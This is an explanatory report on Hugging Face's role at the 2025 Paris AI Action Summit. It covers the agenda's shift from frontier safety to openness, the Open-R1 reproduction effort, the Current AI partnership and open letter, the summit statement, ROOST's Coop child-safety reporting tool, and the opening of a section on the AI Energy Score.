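# Clément Delangue and Hugging Face at the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris

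## How the summit agenda moved from safety to openness, 2023 to January 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. It was the third summit in a series, after Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. The British organisers had focused on the catastrophic dangers of the most capable AI models, but the French gave most of their programme to innovation, wider access and AI in the public interest, which dismayed many people who work on AI safety. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, signed an open letter backing Current AI, the public-interest partnership that President Emmanuel Macron launched at the summit.

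Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish AI models, datasets and small applications for others to download. In June 2023, Delangue told the US House Science Committee that it hosted over 200,000 open models, 50,000 open datasets and 100,000 applications. TIME, which interviewed him that year, called the company Paris-based, but Delangue, who is French, told Congress that he and his two co-founders had started it as an American company. It is a for-profit business whose investors include the venture firm Lux Capital and the software company Salesforce. Public hosting is free, and the company charges for subscriptions and computing power. If the best models were available only through their makers' own paid services, Hugging Face would have far less to host and its customers would have less reason to use it. Delangue therefore has a commercial interest in arguing for openness, and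 his evidence needs checking like that of any interested party.

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer sets through training. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code. *Open-source AI* is AI released for anyone to use, study, change and share, though people disagree about how much a developer must publish for it to qualify. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, issued a definition for AI in October 2024. That definition drew criticism over data disclosure, according to *AI Action Summit* (2025), a report by OpenUK, a British industry body for open technology. *Frontier risk* means the danger of severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or loss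 of human control. *Public-interest AI* means data, models and tools that people build and share for social benefit rather than mainly for one company's profit.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to a declaration on the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop domestic policies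 to address them, including tests and public research, but the declaration set no binding rules.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union went further by agreeing with leading developers to collaborate on testing the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks. China was not in this group. The developers listed by the UK Government (2023) included Meta and the French start-up Mistral AI, which released open-weight models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which kept their best models closed. The United Kingdom also announced its AI Safety Institute, a public body to carry out such tests, and commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the state of the science.

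Open models came up repeatedly, mostly as a problem. A roundtable on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, granted that they help transparency and research, but objected that nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, even if it turns out to have a dangerous capability. A company can filter or switch off a closed model that runs on its own computers, but not copies of an open model on other people's machines. The scientific roundtable asked participants to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and warned against the concentration of power that the internet had brought. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises both roundtables. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) listed open release as a topic for later meetings, citing possible safety risks as well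 as benefits for innovation and transparency.

Advocates of openness were dissatisfied with the Bletchley summit. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* described open source as still "left out in the cold", and reported Yi's doubt that the open-source tradition he had grown up with could continue for very large models. OpenUK later repeated a story that the words "open source" were spoken only twice at Bletchley, which is hard to reconcile with the official summaries, in which four of the eight roundtables touch on open models. The complaint is more convincing as one about emphasis. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published around the time of the summit, accepted that bad actors can abuse open models but argued that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. The open-source camp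 was represented at the summit, as Hugging Face was on the British list of confirmed participants.

The Seoul summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, widened the agenda a little. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a declaration for "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI, and ministers from a larger group endorsed the same three aims. The main promise from industry stayed close to the concerns of the Bletchley summit. Sixteen companies, again including Meta and Mistral AI, promised that before the next summit, in France, they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks, with thresholds beyond which they would judge a risk intolerable.

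### How France recast the third meeting

The British chair's summary had referred to France as the host of a future "AI Safety Summit". By the time the French government presented its programme, "action" had replaced "safety" in the title. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), published on 22 January, gave three objectives: access to "independent, safe and reliable AI" for a wide range of users, AI that does less environmental damage, and effective and inclusive global governance. The ministry justified the meeting by pointing to how quickly AI was changing health, education and work. The challenges it listed included the reliability of information, basic rights and accessibility, but not weapons or loss of control, which had been central to the Bletchley discussions.

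Five themes organised the work. Akin's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* (2025), a law firm's summary, sets out their aims:

- Public-interest AI: build "critical open public infrastructure" for social, economic and environmental benefit.
- Future of work: discuss how AI can raise productivity and well-being.
- Innovation and culture: support AI businesses that work with other sectors, especially the creative industries.
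- Trust in AI: strengthen the means of building trust, on the basis of scientific consensus about safety and security.
- Global AI governance: shape an international framework that builds on United Nations work and existing partnerships.

The programme placed openness under its first theme, as a feature of infrastructure that governments might pay for, whereas at Bletchley it had been treated as a property of models that governments might need to restrict. The change also suited France, which had more to announce under an agenda of investment and shared tools than under one of testing American models. On the same page, the ministry advertised the country as a global leader in AI, with 600 specialised start-ups and two national supercomputers.

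French salesmanship was only one reason for the change. Many participants at Bletchley had asked governments to treat present harms, such as bias, disinformation and inequality, with the same energy as frontier risk, and several had raised the position of developing countries with little computing power. France worked from this wider list of concerns. More than 800 participants from companies, research and non-governmental organisations met in preparatory groups from the summer of 2024, and about 30 countries and international institutions sat on the steering committee.

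The French programme placed the scientific report that Britain had commissioned under "Trust in AI". Bengio and about 100 other experts published this first full International AI Safety Report on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the summit. It reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, from malicious use and malfunction to wider social effects, and makes no policy recommendations. Its position on open-weight models is close to that of the Bletchley roundtable: publishing weights helps research and innovation, but it also makes safeguards easier to remove, and a developer cannot recall a flawed model from everyone who has downloaded it. The French programme included these findings but, unlike the British one, did not make them the reason for the meeting.

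### Delangue's position before Paris

Delangue had set out his views well before France hosted a summit more receptive to them. He appeared before Congress on 22 June 2023, more than four months before the Bletchley summit. In his spoken testimony he credited most of the recent progress in AI to openly published research and software, and argued that openness spreads the economic gains to small companies. He also made a safety argument, saying that open models give universities, civil society and policymakers the means to "counterbalance the power of big private companies".

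His prepared text, *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (Delangue, 2023), was more guarded and stopped well short of demanding that developers release everything. He wrote that fully closed systems can hide illegal or harmful data from auditors and democratic institutions, that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors", and that every system needs measures against misuse. He said his company relied on documentation for each model, restricted access to sensitive ones, community moderation, and licences that forbid certain uses. He also asked Congress for public computing resources for researchers and more money for NIST, the US standards agency.

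His evidence was narrower than his conclusion. He cited a University of Maryland team's research on watermarking, a way of marking AI-written text so that software can detect it. The team had worked on an open model from Meta, and the research is a fair example of safety work that needs access to a model's internals. His other main evidence was a Stanford University study of how far model providers complied with the European Union's draft AI Act. BigScience, an open project that Hugging Face had led, was the only provider to score above 75 per cent. But many of the study's requirements concerned disclosure, where an open project has a natural advantage. A regulator could learn little from a high score about whether someone could use a more powerful open model to build a weapon.

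This question came up at the hearing. Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, recommended compulsory testing of the largest models before anyone published or open-sourced them, because afterwards "we're unable to take it back". Delangue replied that secrecy slows the United States down more than it slows China, which did not address Matheny's point about irreversibility. Their positions were perhaps closer than the exchange suggests, since Delangue had already endorsed staged releases, but they differed on whether the state should require a test first.

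Delangue made this case most sharply to TIME later in 2023. Asked whether advanced AI would be safer in the hands of a few large companies, he said that "the biggest risk is actually to have power and understanding concentrated" in that way, and added that regulators cannot regulate what they do not understand. He held to this argument more consistently than any other. People who fear monopoly more than misuse will accept it, but those who think a single act of misuse could kill a great many people will want to know what the counterpowers can do once a model is released.

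By the end of 2024 Delangue had changed his mind about which country would lead in AI. Posting on Hugging Face's site on 2 December as clem (2024), he predicted that China would start to lead in 2025 "as a consequence of leading the open-source AI race". Eighteen months earlier he had told Congress that openness would keep America ahead. Both predictions assumed that whoever shares most moves fastest. In the same post he said his forecast that open language models would match the best closed ones had come true, naming QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He said his forecast that people would talk much more about AI's environmental impact had not.

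### DeepSeek-R1 and the attempt to reproduce it

The prediction gained some support seven weeks later, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model with almost no conditions. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem at length before answering. This takes more computation per question but gives better results in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had introduced the approach with its o1 model in September 2024 but did not publish the method. R1 performed about as well as o1, and DeepSeek published a report on how it had trained the model.

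*Open-R1*, a post by Hugging Face researchers, explains how DeepSeek trained R1. DeepSeek started from V3, a large general model it had already built. It first trained a version called R1-Zero purely by reinforcement learning. The model produced many answers, received rewards for those that were correct and properly laid out, and became more likely to answer in similar ways. R1-Zero learned to break problems into steps and check its own work, but its writing was hard to follow. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a small set of clear examples, then applied more reinforcement learning and filtered out poor answers.

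DeepSeek's release quickly affected opinion. Its app topped Apple's productivity chart, and shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell by at least 15 per cent in a day. OpenUK recorded that ten days after the release Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, conceded that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. Governments preparing for the Paris summit could now point to an openly available model near the front of the field, from a company that had used fewer and less advanced chips than its American rivals. This made the French aim of independent AI look more attainable. It also weakened the argument that American restraint over open models would prevent China from gaining strong AI capabilities.

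Some of the excitement about R1 rested on an imprecise cost figure. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model* (2025) put R1's total cost at 5.6 million dollars, but Hugging Face's researchers gave almost the same figure, 5.5 million, for training V3 alone, which excludes the work of turning V3 into R1. More important for the summit's argument, R1 showed that an open-weight model could compete, but not that releasing one is safe. For anyone who had worried at Bletchley about models that nobody can withdraw, R1 was a much more capable example.

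Nor was R1 open source in the full sense. DeepSeek had withheld its training data and code. Elie Bakouch, a Hugging Face engineer, called the model another "black box" for that reason, much like OpenAI's. Within days of the release he and his colleagues began Open-R1, an attempt to rebuild the missing parts in public with the help of a cluster of 768 Nvidia processors. They planned to proceed in three steps:

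1. Have R1 generate worked solutions and train small models on them, a technique called distillation.
2. Reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, which would require new datasets.
3. Take a base model through the whole sequence of training stages.

SiliconANGLE reported that the company hoped to finish in a few weeks and quoted the analyst Holger Mueller, who thought the lack of DeepSeek's data would make that difficult.

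He was largely right. On 10 February, the day the summit opened, the team released 220,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems, and models trained on them matched DeepSeek's own small models. The team completed the first step on 26 May 2025, with a dataset of 350,000 worked solutions and a small model trained on them. That model scored 52.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems, where DeepSeek's equivalent scored 51.3, and 89.0 on an easier set, where DeepSeek's scored 93.5. *Open R1*, Hugging Face's page for the project, gives these results and in May 2026 still did not list the second or third step as complete. The finished part is useful to anyone who wants to train a small reasoning model, but its data came from R1, so it does not show what DeepSeek used to make R1.

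Other developers began using R1 before it had been fully reproduced. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) reports that companies put R1 straight into their products and adapted it for their own fields, and that the Chinese firm Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. Among models less than a year old, Chinese ones had more downloads than those of any other country. These figures measure popularity only on Hugging Face's own platform. They support the open-source half of Delangue's prediction, but downloads cannot show who leads in AI as a whole.

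## The open letter, Current AI and the summit statement

DeepSeek-R1 had been released three weeks before the summit opened, and Delangue, whose site distributed it, was an obvious person to speak about it. Maddyness (2025), a start-up news outlet, listed him that morning among the executives who would attend, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but mentioned no speech or demonstration by him. English and French coverage from 9 to 11 February appears to contain no speech, interview or post of his about the summit. His only known personal contribution is his signature on an open letter, which ten other people also signed, so its wording is poor evidence of how he would have made the case himself.

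Sasha Luccioni, Hugging Face's AI and climate lead, spoke on a panel about sustainable AI on 10 February with Patrick Pouyanné, head of the oil company TotalEnergies, according to the programme of Project Syndicate, an opinion publisher that broadcast from the summit. Another panel in the programme covered AI in the public interest, the subject of the letter. It included two of Delangue's co-signatories, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Ren Ito of the Japanese company Sakana AI, but nobody from Hugging Face.

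Hugging Face also co-hosted the closing party with OpenAI and the French start-up H Company at Station F, a start-up campus in Paris. Varza, who ran the campus and was the summit's envoy for innovation and culture, announced it as a "BIG, FAT PARTY" in *AI Action Summit Comes to STATION F* (2025).

### What the signatories asked for

Kahn's *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter* (2025), published in Fortune on 9 February, counted ten "initial signatories". The Star's *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership*, published the same day, counted eleven. Current AI's press release of 11 February, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), names all eleven, so that is the final figure, and presumably one person signed late.

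The signatories included Arthur Mensch, whose company Mistral AI sold both open and closed models, and Fidji Simo, the head of the delivery company Instacart and a member of OpenAI's board. They were not an open-source lobby, but they could agree because they were calling for shared resources, and nothing in Kahn's account suggests that they asked any company to open its own models. Their central claim was that "to achieve the best out of AI, society must be in charge". Current AI's website had almost the same sentence, according to a copy of the site's text in the grants directory Granted AI. This suggests that the partnership's staff helped draft the letter, and is another reason not to credit the words to Delangue.

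The first of the four demands Kahn reports was for "high-value data sets" that the public could use in "privacy-preserving and safe ways". The signatories expected researchers to use them against diseases such as cancer, and start-ups to build products on them. They didn't specify which data they meant, though Kahn inferred that some of it would be biological or medical. That leaves open the difficult question of who may see which data, because medical records are most useful when they are detailed, but the same detail can identify patients.

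The second demand was for incentives to develop "smaller, open AI models that cater to people's needs" and do less environmental damage. This suited Hugging Face, which builds small models. It also avoided most of the dispute at Bletchley, because a small model is usually less capable, and so less dangerous, than a large one released at the same time. But a month later, Hugging Face's policy staff wrote that work that had needed models with over 100 billion parameters two years earlier now needed only 2 billion. If they were right, small open models will eventually have the capabilities that worry people in today's large ones.

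The third demand mentioned safety, calling for open-source AI that is more transparent, safer and more accessible. A developer can make a model more transparent and accessible by publishing more. Making it safer is harder, because someone who downloads a fully documented model can still misuse it. Kahn mentions no safety test or standard that the signatories proposed.

Lastly, the signatories wanted research into how people use AI in education, healthcare and homecare, including how AI harms them. Many participants at Bletchley had made a similar request. Of the four demands, this one offered the signatories' companies the least direct commercial benefit.

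None of these demands concerns frontier risk. The letter supported a fund for public goods and didn't have to cover every danger, so Hugging Face's absence from the frontier-risk debate in Paris is less significant than it would be if the letter had addressed AI policy as a whole. Still, RAND's president had raised the problem of irreversible release with Delangue in Congress in 2023, and the letter added nothing to Delangue's answer.

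### Who backs Current AI

The letter's practical purpose was to support Current AI, which the French government and its partners announced as a 400-million-dollar investment. The partnership planned to work in three areas:

- Data: give more people access to valuable, locally relevant datasets, especially in media, healthcare and education.
- Openness: promote open standards and tools, so that others can use and adapt AI.
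- Accountability: develop ways to audit AI systems and involve the public in overseeing them.

Current AI divided its backers into four groups. The seven core partners were the French government, Google, Salesforce, the AI Collaborative, and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. Nine countries were "country partners". Hugging Face was one of five "supporters", with Instacart, Sakana AI, the French start-up Pleias and the Norrsken Foundation. The eleven signatories of the letter were the "champions".

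Each of the five supporters had a founder or senior executive among the champions. The release names several funders but doesn't describe any supporter as one, so the supporters probably lent their names, and perhaps later their engineers, rather than money. Salesforce, one of the core partners, is also an investor in Hugging Face. Google's presence is more awkward, because President Macron promoted the project as a way of "diversifying the market". Large companies may have good reasons to fund shared datasets, but they are unlikely to keep funding a project that weakens their own position.

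The release also gives two figures for governments. Its text mentions eight that had committed before the summit, but its list has nine: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. The most likely explanation is that the eight exclude France, which was both the host and a core partner.

Backers had committed 400 million dollars to the partnership. MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* gives the fundraising target as 2.5 billion dollars over five years. France promised 100 million euros, about a quarter of the initial sum.

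### What it had paid out and built by late 2026

Current AI spent much of its first year organising itself. It announced an interim committee in May 2025 and a closer partnership with Morocco in July (Current AI, 2025). Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, had previously run AI strategy at Mozilla. Current AI then worked with the Indian government's language unit to build Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI offline in 22 Indian languages, and published the design for others to build on.

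Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after its launch. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* reports that it gave a total of $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The money pays for datasets in more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory, and tools for auditing AI systems. Bdeir admitted that none of the four had fully worked out who should own the data.

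The grants come to less than one per cent of the 400 million dollars. That comparison is a little unfair, because it leaves out the cost of the Indian device and of Current AI's other products, and the backers had not promised to spend everything at once. Granted AI's listing spreads the commitment over five years. Even on that schedule the grants were small, and no larger total seems to have become public by December 2026. When an interviewer asked whether such a sum could make a difference, Bdeir replied that "scale is not always the measure". That is a fair answer for a dataset in a neglected language, which a small team can build well, but it is less convincing for an organisation that wants open technology at every level, from chips to applications, and a budget of 2.5 billion dollars.

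Outsiders also have trouble seeing how Current AI chooses whom to fund. According to Granted AI, Current AI's website listed no open calls, grant sizes or deadlines for 2026, and it had distributed much of its money through partnerships and direct contact. That may be reasonable for a private foundation, but Current AI takes public money and has made accountability one of its three aims, so it should expect questions about this approach.

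Hugging Face's most concrete contribution was to Alpha Chat, an experimental open-source chatbot that Current AI launched in July 2026. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, assembled it in seven weeks from parts they each supplied. It was the first product of AI Potluck, a 12-month project to build an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source components.

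EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* describes how the chatbot, Alpha Chat, works. EPFL, a Swiss technical university, developed the underlying model, Apertus, with ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The developers published the training data and methods as well as the weights, so Apertus is much more fully open than DeepSeek-R1. Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person or try to keep people talking. Users can see how much time and energy they have spent and which tools the software is using, and they can delete all their data with one click.

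These choices follow parts of the letter fairly directly, particularly its calls for transparency and for models with less environmental impact. They also show that organisations can assemble a usable chatbot quickly when others have already paid for the expensive parts. Training Apertus needed a national supercomputer, and building Alpha Chat in seven weeks doesn't make such training cheaper. Alpha Chat's launch also didn't show whether many people would choose it over commercial products. The Next Web raised the same doubt about Current AI's larger plan, because companies with far more money already give models away to win customers.

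### The summit statement and its signatories

The summit closed with a non-binding declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which carries Hugging Face's name rather than Delangue's. The United States and United Kingdom declined to sign it. The open letter can hardly have influenced the statement, because the Council of the European Union (2025) had sent a text to member states' delegations on 7 February, two days before the letter appeared.

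The signatories supported openness in general terms. They committed to solutions "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks", which leaves each government free to restrict open models under its own law. A later passage lists "open" among the qualities AI should have, along with inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. Neither passage requires or forbids anyone to publish a model.

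The summit statement mentions market concentration, the danger Delangue had stressed most often, only in saying that innovation should thrive by "avoiding market concentration". It names no measure against it, such as merger control or public computing power for smaller developers. The closest it comes is a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" that nine founding governments had launched. The statement doesn't mention Current AI by name, but eight of those nine governments were also Current AI's country partners, so the two are probably parts of one effort. The lists of governments differ in that the statement's includes India but not Switzerland.

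On safety, the signatories mostly discussed past efforts. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. They promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. They set no tests or risk thresholds, and did not mention the risks of AI helping people make weapons or of humans losing control of AI. A footnote limited the statement to civil uses of AI, as at the earlier summits. The signatories were more specific about energy and work. They welcomed an observatory of AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

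Official lists of the summit statement's signatories differ. The French presidency's version of 11 February has 73 numbered entries, but Estonia appears twice, which leaves 57 states, counting the Vatican, and 15 organisations. Hugging Face is number 71 and the only company. Nearby entries include Sciences Po, a Paris university, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. The Canadian prime minister's copy omits Hugging Face because it lists only states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. It has 58 states, the extra one being Cambodia. Reuters (Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill) reported that the presidency thought more countries might sign in the hours after the event, which would explain Cambodia's addition.

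Hugging Face did sign, though the list doesn't show who signed for it. The signature had little practical effect because the text sets no specific requirements for companies. On the same day, Hugging Face became a founding member of a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, which France led with two United Nations agencies. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists 91 partners, including Nvidia and Mistral AI. Britain backed the coalition despite refusing to sign the summit statement. Hugging Face also took part in two technical projects launched in Paris, the ROOST safety tools and the AI Energy Score.

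### The same case made in Washington

A month after the Paris summit, Hugging Face (2025) argued for openness in a paper responding to the White House's request for advice on a national AI plan. The United States had not signed the summit statement. Three Hugging Face staff, Avijit Ghosh, Yacine Jernite and Irene Solaiman, wrote the paper, and Delangue's name isn't on it. Its opening line calls Hugging Face a "U.S. company", whereas the summit organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* had listed it among France's AI champions.

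Many of the requests repeat those in the letter in more detail. Where the letter's signatories had asked for public datasets, Ghosh, Jernite and Solaiman proposed tax incentives for organisations that contribute data, and trusts to manage health and climate data under rules on consent and anonymity. They said the need was urgent because publishers were selling data to closed developers for hundreds of millions of dollars, which small open developers couldn't match. They asked for research into efficient models and for federal standards for measuring energy use. They also added a request for public computing power for open-source projects, which Delangue had requested for researchers in 2023.

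In Paris the signatories had spoken of "global public goods", but in Washington Hugging Face's staff gave different reasons, writing that the United States "must lead in open-source AI and open science" and promising AI "aligned with American values". Delangue had already told Congress much the same before the first summit, and most lobbyists fit their case to the government they are addressing. But the two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if anyone can download a model, Chinese and French companies gain from it as well as American ones. The staff's best answer was that whoever writes widely used open software shapes the standards that others adopt. That could give the United States influence, though much less control than it would have over a technology it kept to itself.

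Some of the evidence was weak. The authors cited research suggesting that $4 billion invested in open systems could generate $8 trillion in value. Their supporting figures, such as a contribution of €65 to €95 billion to the European economy in 2018, describe ordinary open-source software and give little idea of how much additional spending on open AI models would earn. The authors also wrote that OlympicCoder, a small model from the Open-R1 project, beat Anthropic's latest Claude model, but they described the test as mathematics in one place and coding in another.

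Hugging Face gave safety more space in this paper than the signatories had in the letter, but treated it almost entirely as a matter of cybersecurity. The company argued that AI systems are "first and foremost digital information systems", so developers should apply the methods that have made open-source software more secure. It recommended thorough documentation, government partnerships to evaluate models in the open, and models that sensitive institutions can run on computers cut off from the internet. This is sound advice for an organisation that wants to protect itself from faulty or compromised AI, but it is less suited to preventing deliberate misuse. When programmers find a flaw in ordinary software, most users install the fix because the flaw threatens them. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model to do harm has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

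## Hugging Face's part in the safety tools and energy ratings launched in Paris

Hugging Face had a small part in ROOST, a non-profit that builds free safety software for online platforms, and a leading part in the AI Energy Score, a public rating of how much energy AI models use. Delangue's staff, rather than Delangue, spoke for the company on both. Yacine Jernite, who later co-wrote Hugging Face's paper for the White House, argued for ROOST, and Sasha Luccioni led the energy ratings.

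### Why ROOST began with child safety

ROOST stands for Robust Open Online Safety Tools. Its founding president, Camille François, is a professor at Columbia University who previously worked at Google. She and her colleagues developed the project at Columbia's Institute of Global Politics and launched it in Paris on 10 February 2025. The founding partners were Google, OpenAI, the chat service Discord, the games platform Roblox, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and four philanthropic organisations. Tech.eu reported in *New ROOST initiative launches at Paris AI Summit* (2025) that ROOST had raised more than 27 million dollars for its first four years, while François gave the figure as 28 million in *Launching ROOST*.

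Hugging Face was in a second group, the launch partners, along with Mozilla, Microsoft, the social network Bluesky and others. François thanked Delangue and three of his colleagues for being "on the journey with us since the UK Safety Summit", but didn't say what Delangue had done.

The founders wanted to spare companies from having to build their own safety tools. In 2018 Discord was using Smyte, a start-up that scanned other companies' services for spam and abuse, when Twitter bought it and cut off its customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal. Discord had to build a replacement. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* found that safety engineers commonly built the same tools from scratch at one employer after another. Cybersecurity specialists did the same until the 1990s, when open-source software gave them a shared starting point.

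ROOST said it started with child sexual abuse material because some free tools existed but nobody offered a complete system at little or no cost. It also planned classifiers, models that sort content into categories such as harassment, and a console where moderators could review posts. ROOST doesn't write content rules, so each platform must write its own. Platformer noted that Meta, Reddit and Snap were not listed as partners.

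### From an upload to a report

The console is called Coop. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house that works with the police. A small platform can use Coop for the whole process, which ROOST's *Child Safety (NCMEC)* sets out for users:

1. The platform installs Coop on its own servers and registers with NCMEC.
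2. Coop compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known abuse images. For images that nobody has catalogued, a Google classifier estimates how likely they are to show abuse. Users and moderators can also flag content.
3. Coop gathers everything the same user has uploaded into one case.
4. A reviewer with special permission examines the case, selects the type of incident, classifies each file and adds labels, for example that a file appears to be AI-generated.
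5. The reviewer submits the case. Coop sends NCMEC the files and details, and keeps a record.

The human reviewer matters legally as well as for accuracy. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a US federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the platform has already viewed it. Fuller reports also help, because more than 8 per cent of the technology industry's reports in 2024 contained too little information for NCMEC to tell where the offence happened or which police force should receive the report.

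Kyodo, a messaging platform with six reviewers, runs Coop on servers that cost 260 dollars a month. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) records that the team reviewed about 5,600 cases in one week and sent NCMEC 19 reports in under two weeks. ROOST added that these threats would otherwise have gone undetected. But Kyodo had already been filing reports by hand, and ROOST gave no earlier figure, so the case is better evidence that Coop saved money and labour than that it found more abuse.

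### Jernite's case for open safety tools

In *Safety Tooling needs Open Tech*, published on the day of the launch, Jernite complained that companies tend to treat safety tools as "a guarded competitive advantage rather than a shared good". Small developers can rarely afford to build their own, ready-made tools may not suit their projects, and some owners refuse them access. Jernite wanted open tools for every stage of development, from preparing a dataset to running an app, because systems are less robust if developers add safety measures only at the end.

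Jernite also thought that secrecy made large developers' tools worse. Any safety measure involves trade-offs. A stricter filter, for instance, catches more abuse but removes more harmless posts. When technical staff with commercial targets settle these trade-offs alone, he wrote, they consistently neglect the needs of marginalised people. If companies share open tools, outsiders can criticise the choices built into them, and improvements can spread across the industry.

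Discord's and Kyodo's experiences support what Jernite said about access. He is also right about hidden trade-offs, but publishing code is not the only way to reveal them. OpenAI announced a new classifier for abuse images in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026). The classifier is free, but organisations must apply to use it. OpenAI also published a model card, a document describing how it built and tested the classifier. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI disclosed weaker results on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and said it had not tested the classifier on video. Safety teams need these facts to decide how far to trust the tool. Earlier that year, Jernite, his colleague Margaret Mitchell, François and two other researchers had called for such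 cards.

Some people in the field worry that abusers will evade any safety measure they can study. This is a weak objection to Coop, which organises review work and leaves each platform's data on its own servers. It is a stronger objection to publishing a classifier, because abusers can run a private copy to find out what gets past it.

### Later releases and the Mila guardrail

ROOST took a year to release Coop. In July 2025 it bought the technology of Cove, a start-up that ran moderation software for its customers, and rebuilt it so that platforms could run it themselves. ROOST released the first version in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June (ROOST, *Coop is now a Digital Public Good*, 2026). ROOST's *Coop 1.0* reports that one adopter with tens of millions of users estimated it had cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95 per cent. The adopter isn't named, so the estimate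 is hard to check.

Discord contributed a second program, Osprey, which applies a platform's rules to live activity and helps staff investigate coordinated abuse. It handles more than 50 million events a day at services such as Bluesky, according to ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*. ROOST also distributes open safety models from OpenAI, Roblox, Mistral AI and others.

In 2026 ROOST formed a partnership with Mila, a Montreal research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report. Mila signed the agreement at a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris and announced it on 2 June (Mila, 2026). The partners focused first on young people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, and intended to move on to violent extremism and child sexual exploitation.

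On 9 July, Mila (2026) and ROOST released a test version of a suicide-prevention guardrail. It is a small classifier that flags chatbot responses that encourage suicide or give instructions for it. It runs fast enough on an ordinary computer to check responses during a conversation. Developers can adjust how readily it flags a response and use it alongside broader filters.

ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports that the classifier scored 0.99 on F1 in a test on 1,200 synthetic examples withheld from training. F1 has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of harmful responses caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On a smaller set of indirect and coded cases written by people, the classifier caught about 89 per cent of the harmful responses. The lower figure is probably the better guide to real use, because the synthetic test resembled the training data. The developers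 had yet to test the guardrail thoroughly on real chatbot output. It also classifies each response alone, so it can miss one that is harmful only because of what the user said earlier. Mila stressed that it doesn't replace crisis support or professional care.

These tools deal with harms that moderators already know well. ROOST's plan for the second half of 2026 listed work on mental health, hate speech, grooming and new abuse images, and its existing systems can also match terrorist content and intimate images shared without consent. The plan does not cover biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI or loss of human control. A developer could train a similar classifier to block a chatbot's advice on weapons, but users of an open-weight model could leave it out. ROOST never promised to address these dangers, so the omission counts against the project only if someone presents the project as an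 answer to frontier risk.

### How the AI Energy Score awards its stars

Hugging Face built the AI Energy Score with Salesforce, the AI company Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University. Hugging Face's launch announcement, *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025), covered 166 models and 10 common tasks, including text generation, speech recognition and image generation. The idea came from the energy labels on household appliances.

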